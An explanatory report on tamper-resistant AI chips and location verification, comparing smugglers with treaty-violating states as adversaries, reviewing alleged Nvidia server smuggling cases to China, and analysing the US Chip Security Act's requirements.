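# How much tamper resistance AI chips need against smugglers and against states that break a treaty

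## Two adversaries and the terms for protecting hardware

Accelerators are chips that do the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is a familiar example, and a single frontier developer may use more than 100,000 accelerators. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China. A handful of companies make these chips, and nobody can copy them like software, so researchers in AI governance have proposed building controls into the hardware. A chip could report its location, count the work it has done, or stop running when a licence expires. Whether these controls work depends on how hard it is for the person holding the chip to disable them or falsify their reports.

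The proposals focus mainly on two uses: enforcing export controls in the near term, and later checking that states keep an international agreement limiting AI. Both appear in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. One feature, such as a signed report of the software a chip is running, might serve both uses, but very different people would try to defeat it in each case.

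### A smuggler and a government

A smuggler buys servers through a front company, ships them to a country that export rules bar from having them, and resells them at a profit. CNAS (2024), presenting a working paper on the chip supply chain, named shell companies as a way around the controls. US prosecutors have brought cases of this kind. The feature that most threatens this business is location verification, meaning any method of checking that an exported chip is where its export terms require it to be.

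The other adversary is a government that has signed an agreement on AI and secretly breaks it. This government, the inspected state, owns the hardware under inspection and controls the building that houses it. The inspecting party is the state or agency that relies on the inspection.

| | Smuggler | Inspected state that cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Money | As much as the resale profit will bear | A national budget, with no need for profit |
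| Skill | Paperwork, freight and false identities; must hire technical help | Its own engineers, chip designers and intelligence services |
| Equipment | Workshop tools, or whatever a hired laboratory owns | Laboratories for imaging and altering chips |
| Time | Short, since unsold stock ties up money and invites seizure | Years, with spare chips to practise on |
| Control of the site | A warehouse, briefly | The building, its staff, power and network |
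| Access to chip factories | None | Possibly its own |
| Gain | Money | A military or economic lead |
| Fear | Prison, seizure, a lost shipment | Exposure, retaliation, the end of the agreement |

Security engineers use the term "threat model" for a statement like this of who the attacker is, what they can do, what they want and what they fear. The two adversaries differ most in the row on money. Steve Hanna, an engineer at the chipmaker Infineon, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Why It's So Difficult — And Costly — To Secure Chips* that an attacker will not usually spend a million dollars to earn a thousand, but that some will, such as governments engaged in espionage. Protection that costs more to break than the chip is worth on the black market should therefore stop a smuggler, but it might not stop a government.

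The smuggler's column describes only the person who moves the chip, who may never open it. But the buyer keeps the hardware for years and might have a good laboratory or a state's backing.

The row on factories matters because an attacker can change a chip before anyone installs it. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit during design or manufacture. A backdoor is a hidden function that lets someone other than the owner read from, control or disable a device. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, traced the threats from design through manufacture and found no single countermeasure that gives enough protection. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that the growing complexity of chips makes security circuits harder for attackers to find, but also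 makes trojans harder for defenders to find. A state that makes its own accelerators could build in a way to cheat from the start. This would be much harder for a state that imports them, which would also have to worry that the exporting side could have hidden a backdoor.

### Evidence, resistance and response

Tamper evidence means that interference leaves a lasting trace for someone to find later. For example, the button in the middle of a jam jar's lid pops up the first time anyone opens the jar. The button doesn't stop anyone from opening the jar, and it helps only shoppers who check it.

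Tamper resistance makes interference slow, expensive or unreliable, whether or not anyone later inspects the hardware. A bicycle lock, for example, only delays a thief who has a power tool, but it stops thieves who don't have one.

A design with tamper response detects interference and acts on it. Some cash boxes, for example, stain the banknotes with dye when a robber forces them open, which makes the money useless to the robber. Chips usually respond by erasing stored secrets, which engineers call zeroization, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes responses ranging from zeroization to permanent self-destruction. The drawback is that false alarms also trigger the response. If each chip raised one false alarm every ten years (an invented figure), a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose nearly three a day to false alarms. O'Gara and colleagues warn that in large clusters,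 even a small rate of false alerts could interfere with training.

Tamper evidence and tamper response often depend on an enclosure, a protective shell with sensors or seals around a chip, a server or a rack. Banks and payment firms have long kept small, cool-running security devices in such shells. An accelerator, by contrast, draws hundreds of watts and needs very fast connections to its neighbours, so heat and data have to pass through a shell that is meant to stay closed.

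Advocates sometimes ask for "tamper-proof" hardware. O'Gara and colleagues define this as protection that puts tampering beyond the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker, whereas tamper-resistant protection defeats only some relevant attackers. The term is therefore meaningful only when the relevant attackers are specified. The same sealed server could be tamper-proof if they are all smugglers, but only tamper-resistant if they include a government.

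### Attestation and the secret key

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it runs. A chip signs the statement with a secret key, a long number that is stored inside the chip and should never leave it. The recipient trusts the statement because only that key can produce the signature.

The exchange runs roughly as follows.

1. The inspecting party sends the chip a fresh random number.
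2. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
3. It signs the fingerprint and the random number together with its secret key.
4. The inspecting party checks the signature with a matching public key, which gives away nothing about the secret one.

The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old, honest answer, but someone who has copied the key can still forge a new one. They can sign whatever fingerprint the inspecting party hopes to see while the chip does something else, and the signature will pass verification. Most of the physical protection on a security chip exists to stop that copying. Attestation also covers only the chips that take part in it, which excludes any accelerator in an undeclared building.

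Versions of this technology are widely used. According to CNAS, Google relies on on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But Google owns those chips and wants the check to succeed. O'Gara and colleagues stress that monitoring AI work for compliance is different, because the users may be the attackers and have physical access to the hardware.

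Such a check usually runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that protects code and data from the rest of the machine. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) explains that current versions are secure only if the manufacturer is honest and nobody with access to the machine physically attacks it. A smuggler's customer violates the second assumption, and a government with its own chip industry could violate both. A valid signature is therefore good evidence about the software on a machine if the owner is cooperating, and much weaker evidence otherwise.

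### What an attack costs across many chips

Breaking one chip in a laboratory is a different achievement from breaking a data centre's worth. A simple formula captures most of the difference:

total cost = development cost + number of chips × cost per chip

In a per-device attack, the attacker must repeat most of the work for every chip. If each chip holds its own key and someone has to open the package to extract it, the thousandth chip takes nearly as much work as the second. A reusable attack takes a lot of work to develop but little to repeat on every chip of the same design. A flaw in shared software can make an attack reusable, and so can a single secret shared by every chip.

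Suppose hypothetical attack A costs $1 million to develop and $10 per chip to carry out, while hypothetical attack B costs $50,000 to develop and $5,000 per chip.

| Chips | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,010 | $55,000 |
| 1,000 | $1.01 million | $5.05 million |
| 100,000 | $2 million | about $500 million |

B is the cheaper attack up to about 190 chips, and beyond that A is cheaper by a growing margin. A laboratory that demonstrates B on one chip for $55,000 has shown a real weakness, but the result is little evidence about an operation that needs 100,000 chips.

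If a chip freed of its location check sells for $3,000 more than one that still has it, a smuggler using Attack A breaks even after about 335 chips. Attack B never makes a profit, because freeing each chip costs more than it adds to the price. A specialist who develops Attack A could also sell it to many smugglers, none of whom would then need to move 335 chips or understand how the attack works. Against profit-seekers, a reusable attack is therefore the greater danger, even when its development cost looks prohibitive for any one of them.

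Designers can work on both terms of the formula. If each chip has its own key, stealing one key does not unlock the other chips. Forced updates shorten the life of a software flaw, and the security module that CNAS sketched would block a chip from operating until it had current firmware. O'Gara and colleagues suggest embedding components in materials that are difficult to work with, so that attackers cannot easily turn a laboratory technique into an industrial process. But they also report that the electron microscopes and ion-beam tools used to image and alter chips are getting cheaper. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that invasive attacks on single chips do not scale to thousands. That should hold as long as each chip has to be attacked separately, but a state can afford to spend heavily on looking for a reusable attack.

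### The covert cheater

A government looks stronger than a smuggler in every row of the comparison except the last, on fear, where it is weaker. A covert cheater breaks the rules only where it expects to escape detection.

The idea comes from a cryptography paper, Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010). The paper concerns secure computation, in which parties who distrust one another compute a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their private inputs. Earlier work had mostly planned for two types of participant. A semi-honest participant follows the instructions but tries to learn what it can from the messages, while a malicious one may do anything. Few of the defences against malicious participants were efficient enough to use. Aumann and Lindell argued that many businesses and governments fall between the two types. They will cheat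 actively, but are unwilling to accept the embarrassment and loss of reputation that come with exposure.

Their definition therefore allows that cheating may succeed, but it guarantees a risk of being caught. If a strategy could cheat successfully with probability *p*, the honest parties detect it with probability at least ε × *p*, where ε, the "deterrence factor", is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. One of their protocols achieves a moderate ε with little extra work. One party sends several scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one to check them, then uses the last. With three copies and a similar threefold safeguard on the inputs, ε = (1 − 1/3) × (1 − 1/4) = 1/2. With ten of each, it is about 9/10.

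Aumann and Lindell say that such an adversary weighs the risk of exposure against the benefit. In expected-value terms, deterrence holds when

chance of detection × cost of exposure > gain from cheating

If the gain is worth 10 and exposure costs 100, any chance of detection above 10% is enough. This version assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even after discovery. In the strongest of their three definitions a cheater whom the protocol exposes learns nothing, and they compare the difference to whether a bank robber gets to keep the money. The distinction carries over to treaties. An inspector who finds a secret training run halfway through may stop it, while one who finds it a year later faces a state that already has the model. Where detection also cancels the gain, the condition becomes

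chance of detection × cost of exposure > chance of escaping detection × gain

Suppose the gain and the cost are both 100. Under the first condition, even certain detection would not deter, while under the second, any detection rate above 50% would.

For these reasons, a state can be easier to deter than its technical ability would suggest. Altering a chip and closing it again without a trace is a different skill from just opening it, and the state has to succeed every time. If each altered chip carried an independent 1% chance of exposing the operation, altering 200 of them would carry about an 87% chance of exposure. The chances may not be independent, though, because a state that finds one flawless method may escape detection on all 200. The inspecting party does not need to check every chip, since random sampling can create a substantial risk of detection with a modest number of checks.

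Deterrence fails against a state that is ready to leave the agreement openly. Exposure then does it almost no harm, and the hardware can only slow it down, through tamper resistance or response. Deterrence also fails when the gain from cheating outweighs any penalty the other side could credibly impose. O'Gara and colleagues expect that covert evasion could bring significant economic or military advantages, and a government that believed AI would decide its security might accept a very high risk. Finally, deterrence can fail because signs of tampering are ambiguous. Seals crack and sensors break for innocent reasons, and if the inspected state can plausibly blame a malfunction, exposure does it less harm. Aumann and Lindell's definitions avoid this difficulty by requiring that only parties who really cheated be accused, but hardware in a data centre offers no such guarantee.

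### The CNAS ladder of contexts

CNAS recognised early that the necessary defences depend on where a mechanism is in use, and its report set out three contexts. O'Gara and colleagues quote the definitions:

- In "minimally adversarial" contexts, attackers "do not spend much on attacks, and are very averse to being discovered".
- In "covertly adversarial" contexts, they are more willing to spend "substantial resources" but "still want to avoid being caught doing so".
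- In "openly adversarial" contexts, they will spend "very significant resources" and are "indifferent to this being discovered".

The report's development plan also moved from weaker to stronger protection. In the short term, firmware updates could put an early form of operating licence on exported chips. Tamper-evident devices would come next, and CNAS thought these could be secure enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Further hardening would aim at tamper-proofing, to make inspections less important. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to achieve adequate hardware security, and warned that commercial versions of the technology do not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

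Attackers in each higher category have larger budgets and less fear of discovery. A government that cheats on an agreement fits the covert category well, at least until it decides to withdraw. Ansari, who sorts attackers into commercial, non-state and nation-state tiers, reaches a compatible conclusion, that the right standard is tamper-evident assurance of the kind the International Atomic Energy Agency seeks at nuclear sites, rather than absolute tamper-proofing.

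The smuggling case fits less well, because an attacker's budget doesn't indicate how much they fear discovery. A smuggler fears discovery while the goods are moving. Once the servers are running in a country where US law cannot reach their new owner, that owner may have only a modest budget for attacks and no reason to care whether a seal is broken. Tamper evidence is worth very little against someone whom no inspector will ever visit. The protection there has to work unattended, and defeating it has to cost more than a working chip sells for.

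## How smugglers have moved AI chips to China

By December 2026, US prosecutors had charged 14 people in five cases over Nvidia equipment bound for China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors in Taiwan had charged nine more. The charges are the most detailed public record of how smugglers work, but they cover only people who were caught, and much of what they allege has not been proven.

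### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer, a California company also known as Supermicro, builds servers around Nvidia's accelerators. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with it: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. They did not charge the company. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how the alleged scheme worked.

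1. Liaw and Chang, who worked with brokers for customers in China, had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use.
2. The defendants and that company's executives wrote false records naming it as the end user, so that Super Micro would approve the orders.
3. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to the buyer.
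4. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors call it only "Company-1", but Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, identifies it as OBON, a Bangkok firm. At least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. In a message quoted in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026), Liaw urged an executive at the buyer to speed up orders before 13 May, when new US restrictions were due to start.

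Super Micro's compliance staff responded to the growing orders by holding shipments and starting audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The leases mattered because the buyer had nowhere to put so many machines. US officials say Nvidia should have noticed this, but Nvidia disputes that.

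For a stricter audit in August 2025, Sun and Chang allegedly filled the buyer's warehouses with dummy servers, which were non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes. The real machines had already gone to China. Gerut reports that Sun expected to need about 100 people, plus forklifts, meals and a shuttle bus. The audit counted 2,107 units in three warehouses. Super Micro's compliance employee was allegedly elsewhere during the audit, at entertainment paid for by the buyer.

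In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent its own officer. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and moved them onto the dummies and their boxes, and surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun then allegedly answered the officer's questions under a false name and claimed to work for the buyer's law firm.

These inspections relied heavily on labels, so a replica with the right label can pass them. A non-working replica would fail attestation because it has no secret key to sign with.

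In autumn 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not prove the case against the other two. EconoTimes reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and that Chang remains at large.

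### Operation Gatekeeper, Taiwan and Los Angeles

In December 2025, US prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case in which Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that the company had been inactive for a decade and operated from a vacant office suite. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China.

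More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund Hsu's purchases, so Hsu was largely spending other people's money. A smuggler with such backing is under less pressure to sell quickly and can afford technical help before a sale.

Prosecutors charged a New York businessman whose workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent company, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day.

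Taiwan's Keelung District Prosecutors Office indicted nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers reached China and the other 56 never left Taiwan. Fifty of the 74 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and 8 went through Japan and Hong Kong, according to 24tv.ua's *Працівник Nvidia та 8 його спільників контрабандою постачали передові ШІ-сервери до Китаю*, a Ukrainian report based on the Guardian's. Some of the defendants allegedly set up a sham company in Japan and built fake websites.

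The Taiwanese defendants include an Nvidia manager who shares the surname Chang with the Super Micro defendant but is a different man. Staff have to visit the site of any customer who buys more than eight such servers, and prosecutors see this manager as the key figure who approved the release of the chips. As of July 2026, Taiwan had no law specifically against exporting advanced AI chips to China, so prosecutors relied on offences such as document forgery and breach of trust, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's Most Advanced AI Servers Reached China Despite US Export Controls*.

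The most recent arrest was of Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade, a computer dealer near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. He allegedly smuggled servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two shipping companies in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. Lui and others allegedly provided false documents about who would use the servers and where.

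| | Super Micro | Gatekeeper | Taiwan | Lui |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | Buyer in Southeast Asia | Texas shell company, straw purchasers | Sham company in Japan | False end users |
| Paper | End-user records, leases | Chips described as ordinary computer parts | End-user and customer-check documents | End-user documents |
| Labels | Serial stickers on dummies, unmarked boxes | Nvidia labels replaced | None reported | None reported |
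| Insiders | Co-founder, Taiwan manager | None reported | Nvidia manager, Super Micro staff | None reported |
| Guilty pleas | Sun | Hsu and his company | None reported | None reported |

Smugglers sometimes chose their front companies carelessly. In a Tampa case, the supposed buyer of the chips was a real estate agency that had never completed a property deal. Smuggling hardware through intermediary companies also predates AI chips. In 2006, Super Micro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai.

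### What the smugglers did not need to do

US prosecutors do not accuse anyone in these announcements of altering a chip, its firmware or its keys, and press accounts of the Taiwanese charges mention no such accusation. The defendants changed stickers, boxes and paperwork. They had no reason to alter the chips, which would run as well in China as in Thailand. If exported chips had carried location verification, moving a sticker would not have been enough. The cases therefore show what was enough to get around the controls of 2023 to 2025, but they provide little evidence of the most that smugglers could do.

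Some signs suggest that smugglers could do more. Underground repair shops in China service hundreds of accelerators each month, according to Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report*. People who can repair a board may not be able to extract a key from a chip, but they have tools, spare parts and practice. The Super Micro defendants also allegedly spent money to adapt each time someone checked on them.

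Insiders may be the greater worry. An employee who can lift a compliance hold, or approve a customer without a real site visit, might also be able to falsify the records of where each chip should be. A location check compares a chip's position with those records, so a false entry could defeat the check without any tampering, however well the chip protects its key.

Smugglers will also have more reason to try new methods as routes that rely on paperwork close. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The route Lui allegedly used relied on exports to Malaysia and Singapore not needing one.

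### What a bypass could cost before smuggling stops paying

Three published prices allow a rough estimate of the profit on a smuggled server.

- Lui allegedly paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100 chips, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. That is about $281,000 each.
- In the Taiwanese investigation, roughly 50 servers with newer Blackwell Ultra chips were worth around $21 million, or $420,000 each.
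- Inside China, a listed company bought 28 servers with Blackwell chips for nearly $15 million, or about $535,000 each, according to DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal*, which relays a New York Times investigation.

Lui's servers belong to an older generation, so the best available comparison is between the other two. It gives a margin of about $115,000 per server, or 27%. The estimate of what smugglers could spend on a bypass then rests on these assumptions:

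- The Taiwanese and Chinese figures refer to similar servers, and the $21 million is a price outside China. Neither is certain, and an error here could change the margin severalfold.
- Each server holds eight accelerators, a common design, which makes the margin about $14,000 per chip.
- Freight, middlemen and compensation for the risk of prison take half of that, leaving $7,000 per chip. This is a guess.
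- A chip with a working location check is worth no more in China than outside it, so the whole margin depends on the bypass.
- Prices stay where they are.

The number of chips moved by the Super Micro network alone is easier to bound. If each of the 2,107 units in the August 2025 audit stood in for a real server, the network had moved about 17,000 chips by then. The $510 million of servers from the spring of 2025 would contain between 9,700 chips (at $420,000 a server) and 14,500 (at $281,000). If everything that Company-1 bought went to China, the total would be 48,000 to 71,000 chips.

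Under the cost formula, a bypass is profitable if it costs less than $7,000 per chip, including the development cost spread across all the chips.

| Network | Chips | Most it could spend on a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese group (74 servers) | about 590 | $4 million |
| Super Micro network, from the audit count | about 17,000 | $118 million |
| Super Micro network, all purchases at $420,000 a server | about 48,000 | $333 million |

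At these prices, the previous section's hypothetical Attack A, which costs $1 million to develop and $10 per chip, would pay for itself after 144 chips, or 18 servers. Attack B, which costs $50,000 plus $5,000 per chip, was a sure loss in that section but would break even here after 25 chips. Even the Taiwanese group could have afforded either attack.

A high development cost is weak protection on its own, because it would have to exceed $100 million to deter a network as large as the one prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. At current prices, a cost of more than $7,000 per chip would stop both large and small networks.

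If location checks made smuggled chips scarcer, Chinese buyers would probably pay more for the ones that got through. A 20% rise in the Chinese price would add about $107,000 per server and nearly double smugglers' margin. The most buyers would pay rather than do without depends on their alternatives. Nvidia says that Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers don't need to smuggle Nvidia chips, but some are evidently still paying smugglers for them.

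### How many chips have reached China

Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. The lowest count only machines that someone has individually traced. The New York Times matched serial numbers in Chinese regulatory filings with manufacturers' records and found nearly 400 servers, which would hold about 3,200 chips. Some of these may have been exported legally, since the H200 became eligible for licensed export in December 2025 and the servers' arrival dates are unclear.

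The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of high-end Nvidia processors entered China in three months of 2025. At $35,000 to $67,000 per chip, the range implied by the server prices above, that would be 15,000 to 28,000 chips. The highest figure comes from Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by Engadget. Operators in western China were building data centres with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, and US officials, who give no upper limit, now think smugglers have brought in at least that many.

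Nvidia calls the diversion "a drop in the bucket". Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that a spokesperson put the diversion in recent court cases at less than half of one percent and said that tens of millions of Nvidia's chips are in service in approved countries. Half of one percent of 23 million chips is 115,000, which would be a tiny share of Nvidia's sales but enough to fill the data centres that Bloomberg described in western China. The two sides may therefore disagree less than they appear to. The true total is probably between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand, but there is too little evidence to narrow that range much.

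### The buyers

Alibaba is the largest company that reporters have named as a customer. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the servers that passed through Thailand in the Super Micro case went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. The servers that the New York Times traced belonged to three lesser-known businesses in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui, at least two of which operate data centres. The servers' serial numbers appeared in official filings, so these owners do not seem to have worried much about discovery and would hardly have minded a broken seal.

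Some evidence points towards the Chinese state, but none of it shows that the state directed the smuggling. Lava, an Israeli security firm, detected 32 B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom. Lava could not tell where the chips were, and a telecoms network may carry customers' machines. DNA India reports that US intelligence officials determined that a former data-centre executive with links to the companies in the New York Times investigation had given information to China's Ministry of State Security.

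When Lui was arrested, an FBI official said he had allegedly sold the servers to "the Chinese government". This is the most direct claim of government involvement, but Kovar's account of the charges mentions only a buyer based in China. Prosecutors in the Gatekeeper case did not speculate about whether foreign governments were involved, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

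In the autumn of 2025, Chinese customs teams began inspecting data-centre hardware at major ports, partly to stop smuggled US chips. The Cyberspace Administration of China coordinated the inspections. A government running the smuggling would be unlikely to do this, although one agency may well obstruct smuggling that another tolerates.

The public evidence fits a commercial trade in which some customers may have state connections. Even one such customer would weaken the break-even calculation, which assumes that someone has to earn back the cost of developing a bypass. A government that wanted the chips badly enough could pay for the development and let a state laboratory supply the bypass to smugglers.

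## What the US Chip Security Act would require of exported chips

Smugglers have been getting around controls that rely on paperwork, labels and occasional visits. The Chip Security Act, a bill close to passing in the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to include a way to check whether anyone has diverted them to a country such as China.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, and supporters then tried to add it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December 2026, Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg the next day. She had heard that the bill had changed minimally. At that point negotiators had not released the final defence package,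 and Congress had not passed it.

The latest complete public text appears to be the 28 June version in Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Lawmakers circulated revisions in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so details of the final law may differ.

### What counts as a chip security mechanism

Under the June text, the Secretary of Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The rule covers accelerators and servers for data centres, but exempts ordinary processors, network switches and everything inside the United States. A chip that is already abroad seems to need a mechanism only when someone moves it or sells it on, so the rule would not at first cover most of the chips now in use abroad.

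The definition is broad: "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". It includes four options.

1. Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination.
2. Periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, made by a company with its headquarters in the United States or by another that the Secretary considers reliable.
3. Location checks that use signals from a "trusted landmark server" and run in software or firmware.
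4. Anything else that the Secretary decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The bill calls the second option "attestations", by which it means a company's own assurances, not a chip's signature. US companies that use this option must certify that they keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. Commerce can vary the mechanism by region and buyer. For example, an American cloud company in London might only have to file a statement, while a new firm in Kuala Lumpur might have to accept location checks.

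An audit alone could satisfy the law, even though dummy servers allegedly passed two inspections in the Super Micro case. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal background, objects to the word "periodic". Rehman argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the people being inspected can move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive.

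### Deadlines and the duty to report

| Time after enactment | What Commerce must or may do | If enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism on exports | December 2027 |
| 2 years, then yearly for 3 years | Assess stronger mechanisms | from December 2028 |
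| Up to 2 years after an assessment | Require stronger mechanisms, if it chooses | as late as December 2030 for the first assessment |

The May 2025 version gave Commerce less time to require the first mechanisms, 180 days according to Rehman. It also obliged Commerce to require stronger ones later if it judged them appropriate, while the June text only permits Commerce to do so.

The reporting duty has also changed. According to CSIS, the original bill would have made exporters report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. Under the March committee text, a company would have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that enforces export controls, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted. The company would first get reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The duty includes reporting evidence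 of attempts to "disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" the mechanism.

The later wording is stricter in one way, because a chip that stops answering would trigger a report even without signs of a crime. But the March text required Commerce to include this reporting duty in its final rule, while under the June text Commerce "may include" it. If the June wording survives, Commerce could require location checks without requiring anyone to report failures.

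### The attacker behind the wording

The bill contains no threat model, but it is clearly aimed at smugglers. One aim of the later upgrades is "to identify and monitor smuggling intermediaries". An August 2025 version, filed with the House Rules Committee (2025), was meant to provide better protection from "bad actors" who want to divert or tamper with chips. The June text mentions the Chinese military as a user of AI and of American technology, but not as an attacker that might take a chip apart in a laboratory.

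The technical limits also make most sense if the adversary is a smuggler. The first mechanisms must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, so Commerce cannot base them on better-protected chips that might exist in a few years. The text also does not direct Commerce to require any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The first round of checks would therefore depend on the protection the chips already have.

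The Act addresses tamper resistance mainly in the assessment due after two years, which must examine methods of preventing people from tampering with, disabling or manipulating chips. Commerce must analyse what these methods would cost, whether they would slow the chips down or introduce new vulnerabilities, and how susceptible the methods themselves are to tampering. It must also estimate the "expected costs to implement at-scale methods to tamper with, disable, or manipulate" the chips.

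"At-scale" is the right measure for this adversary, and Commerce's estimate would be most useful if it gave the development cost and the cost per chip separately. The bill sets no minimum cost that an attack must reach, and it does not specify whose costs Commerce should estimate. A state laboratory might routinely carry out an attack that a repair shop could not. The bill mentions "updating and clarifying" threat models only in a list of research that Commerce can support where necessary.

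### Ping-based location checks

In ping-based location verification, a landmark server at a known place sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. If a chip's reply gets back to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, even at the higher speed. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip isn't there. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS would be a poor substitute because attackers can fake the signals and data-centre walls often block them.

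A slow network can make a compliant chip seem farther away than it is, but making a distant chip seem closer is much harder if its key has never left the chip. Someone with a copy of the key could answer location checks from Singapore while the chip worked in Shenzhen.

The chip must also run unaltered firmware, since the firmware controls how the chip uses the key. An owner who could load altered firmware might misuse the key without opening the package, and a flaw shared by every chip of the same model would make the attack reusable.

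Many smugglers would not need either attack, because they could disconnect the chip from the check. The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. A chip that stops responding to the check would therefore work as well in Shenzhen as before, and its buyer would have no reason to pay less.

This changes the earlier break-even estimate of $7,000 per chip, which assumed that a chip with a working location check would sell for no more in China than elsewhere. Under the bill, a bypass would only delay investigators' discovery that the chips had stopped reporting their location. The value of that delay depends on how easily the smuggler could replace the front company. It might be worth almost nothing for a disposable shell company, but a network that had spent two years building up a trusted buyer might pay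 a lot to keep it.

The checks could still greatly reduce smuggling. Company-1 allegedly bought $2.5 billion of servers over about two years. If it had bought them at a steady rate and its orders had ended after three months because chips failed to respond to the checks, it would have received about $310 million worth. This estimate is rough because the real orders came in bursts, but it illustrates how a check that cannot prevent the first diversion might prevent most later ones.

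### The CSET study

The most detailed recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published it in September 2026. The study compares tracking methods on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It rates pings and physical inspections above other geolocation methods, inventory software, video inspections and inspections by mail.

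CSET favours a central ping-based system, with inspectors following up on its leads. Pings are more cost-effective than inspections and scale better. CSET recommends that regulators begin by letting each company use the method it prefers. BIS could then require a single method after a period of testing.

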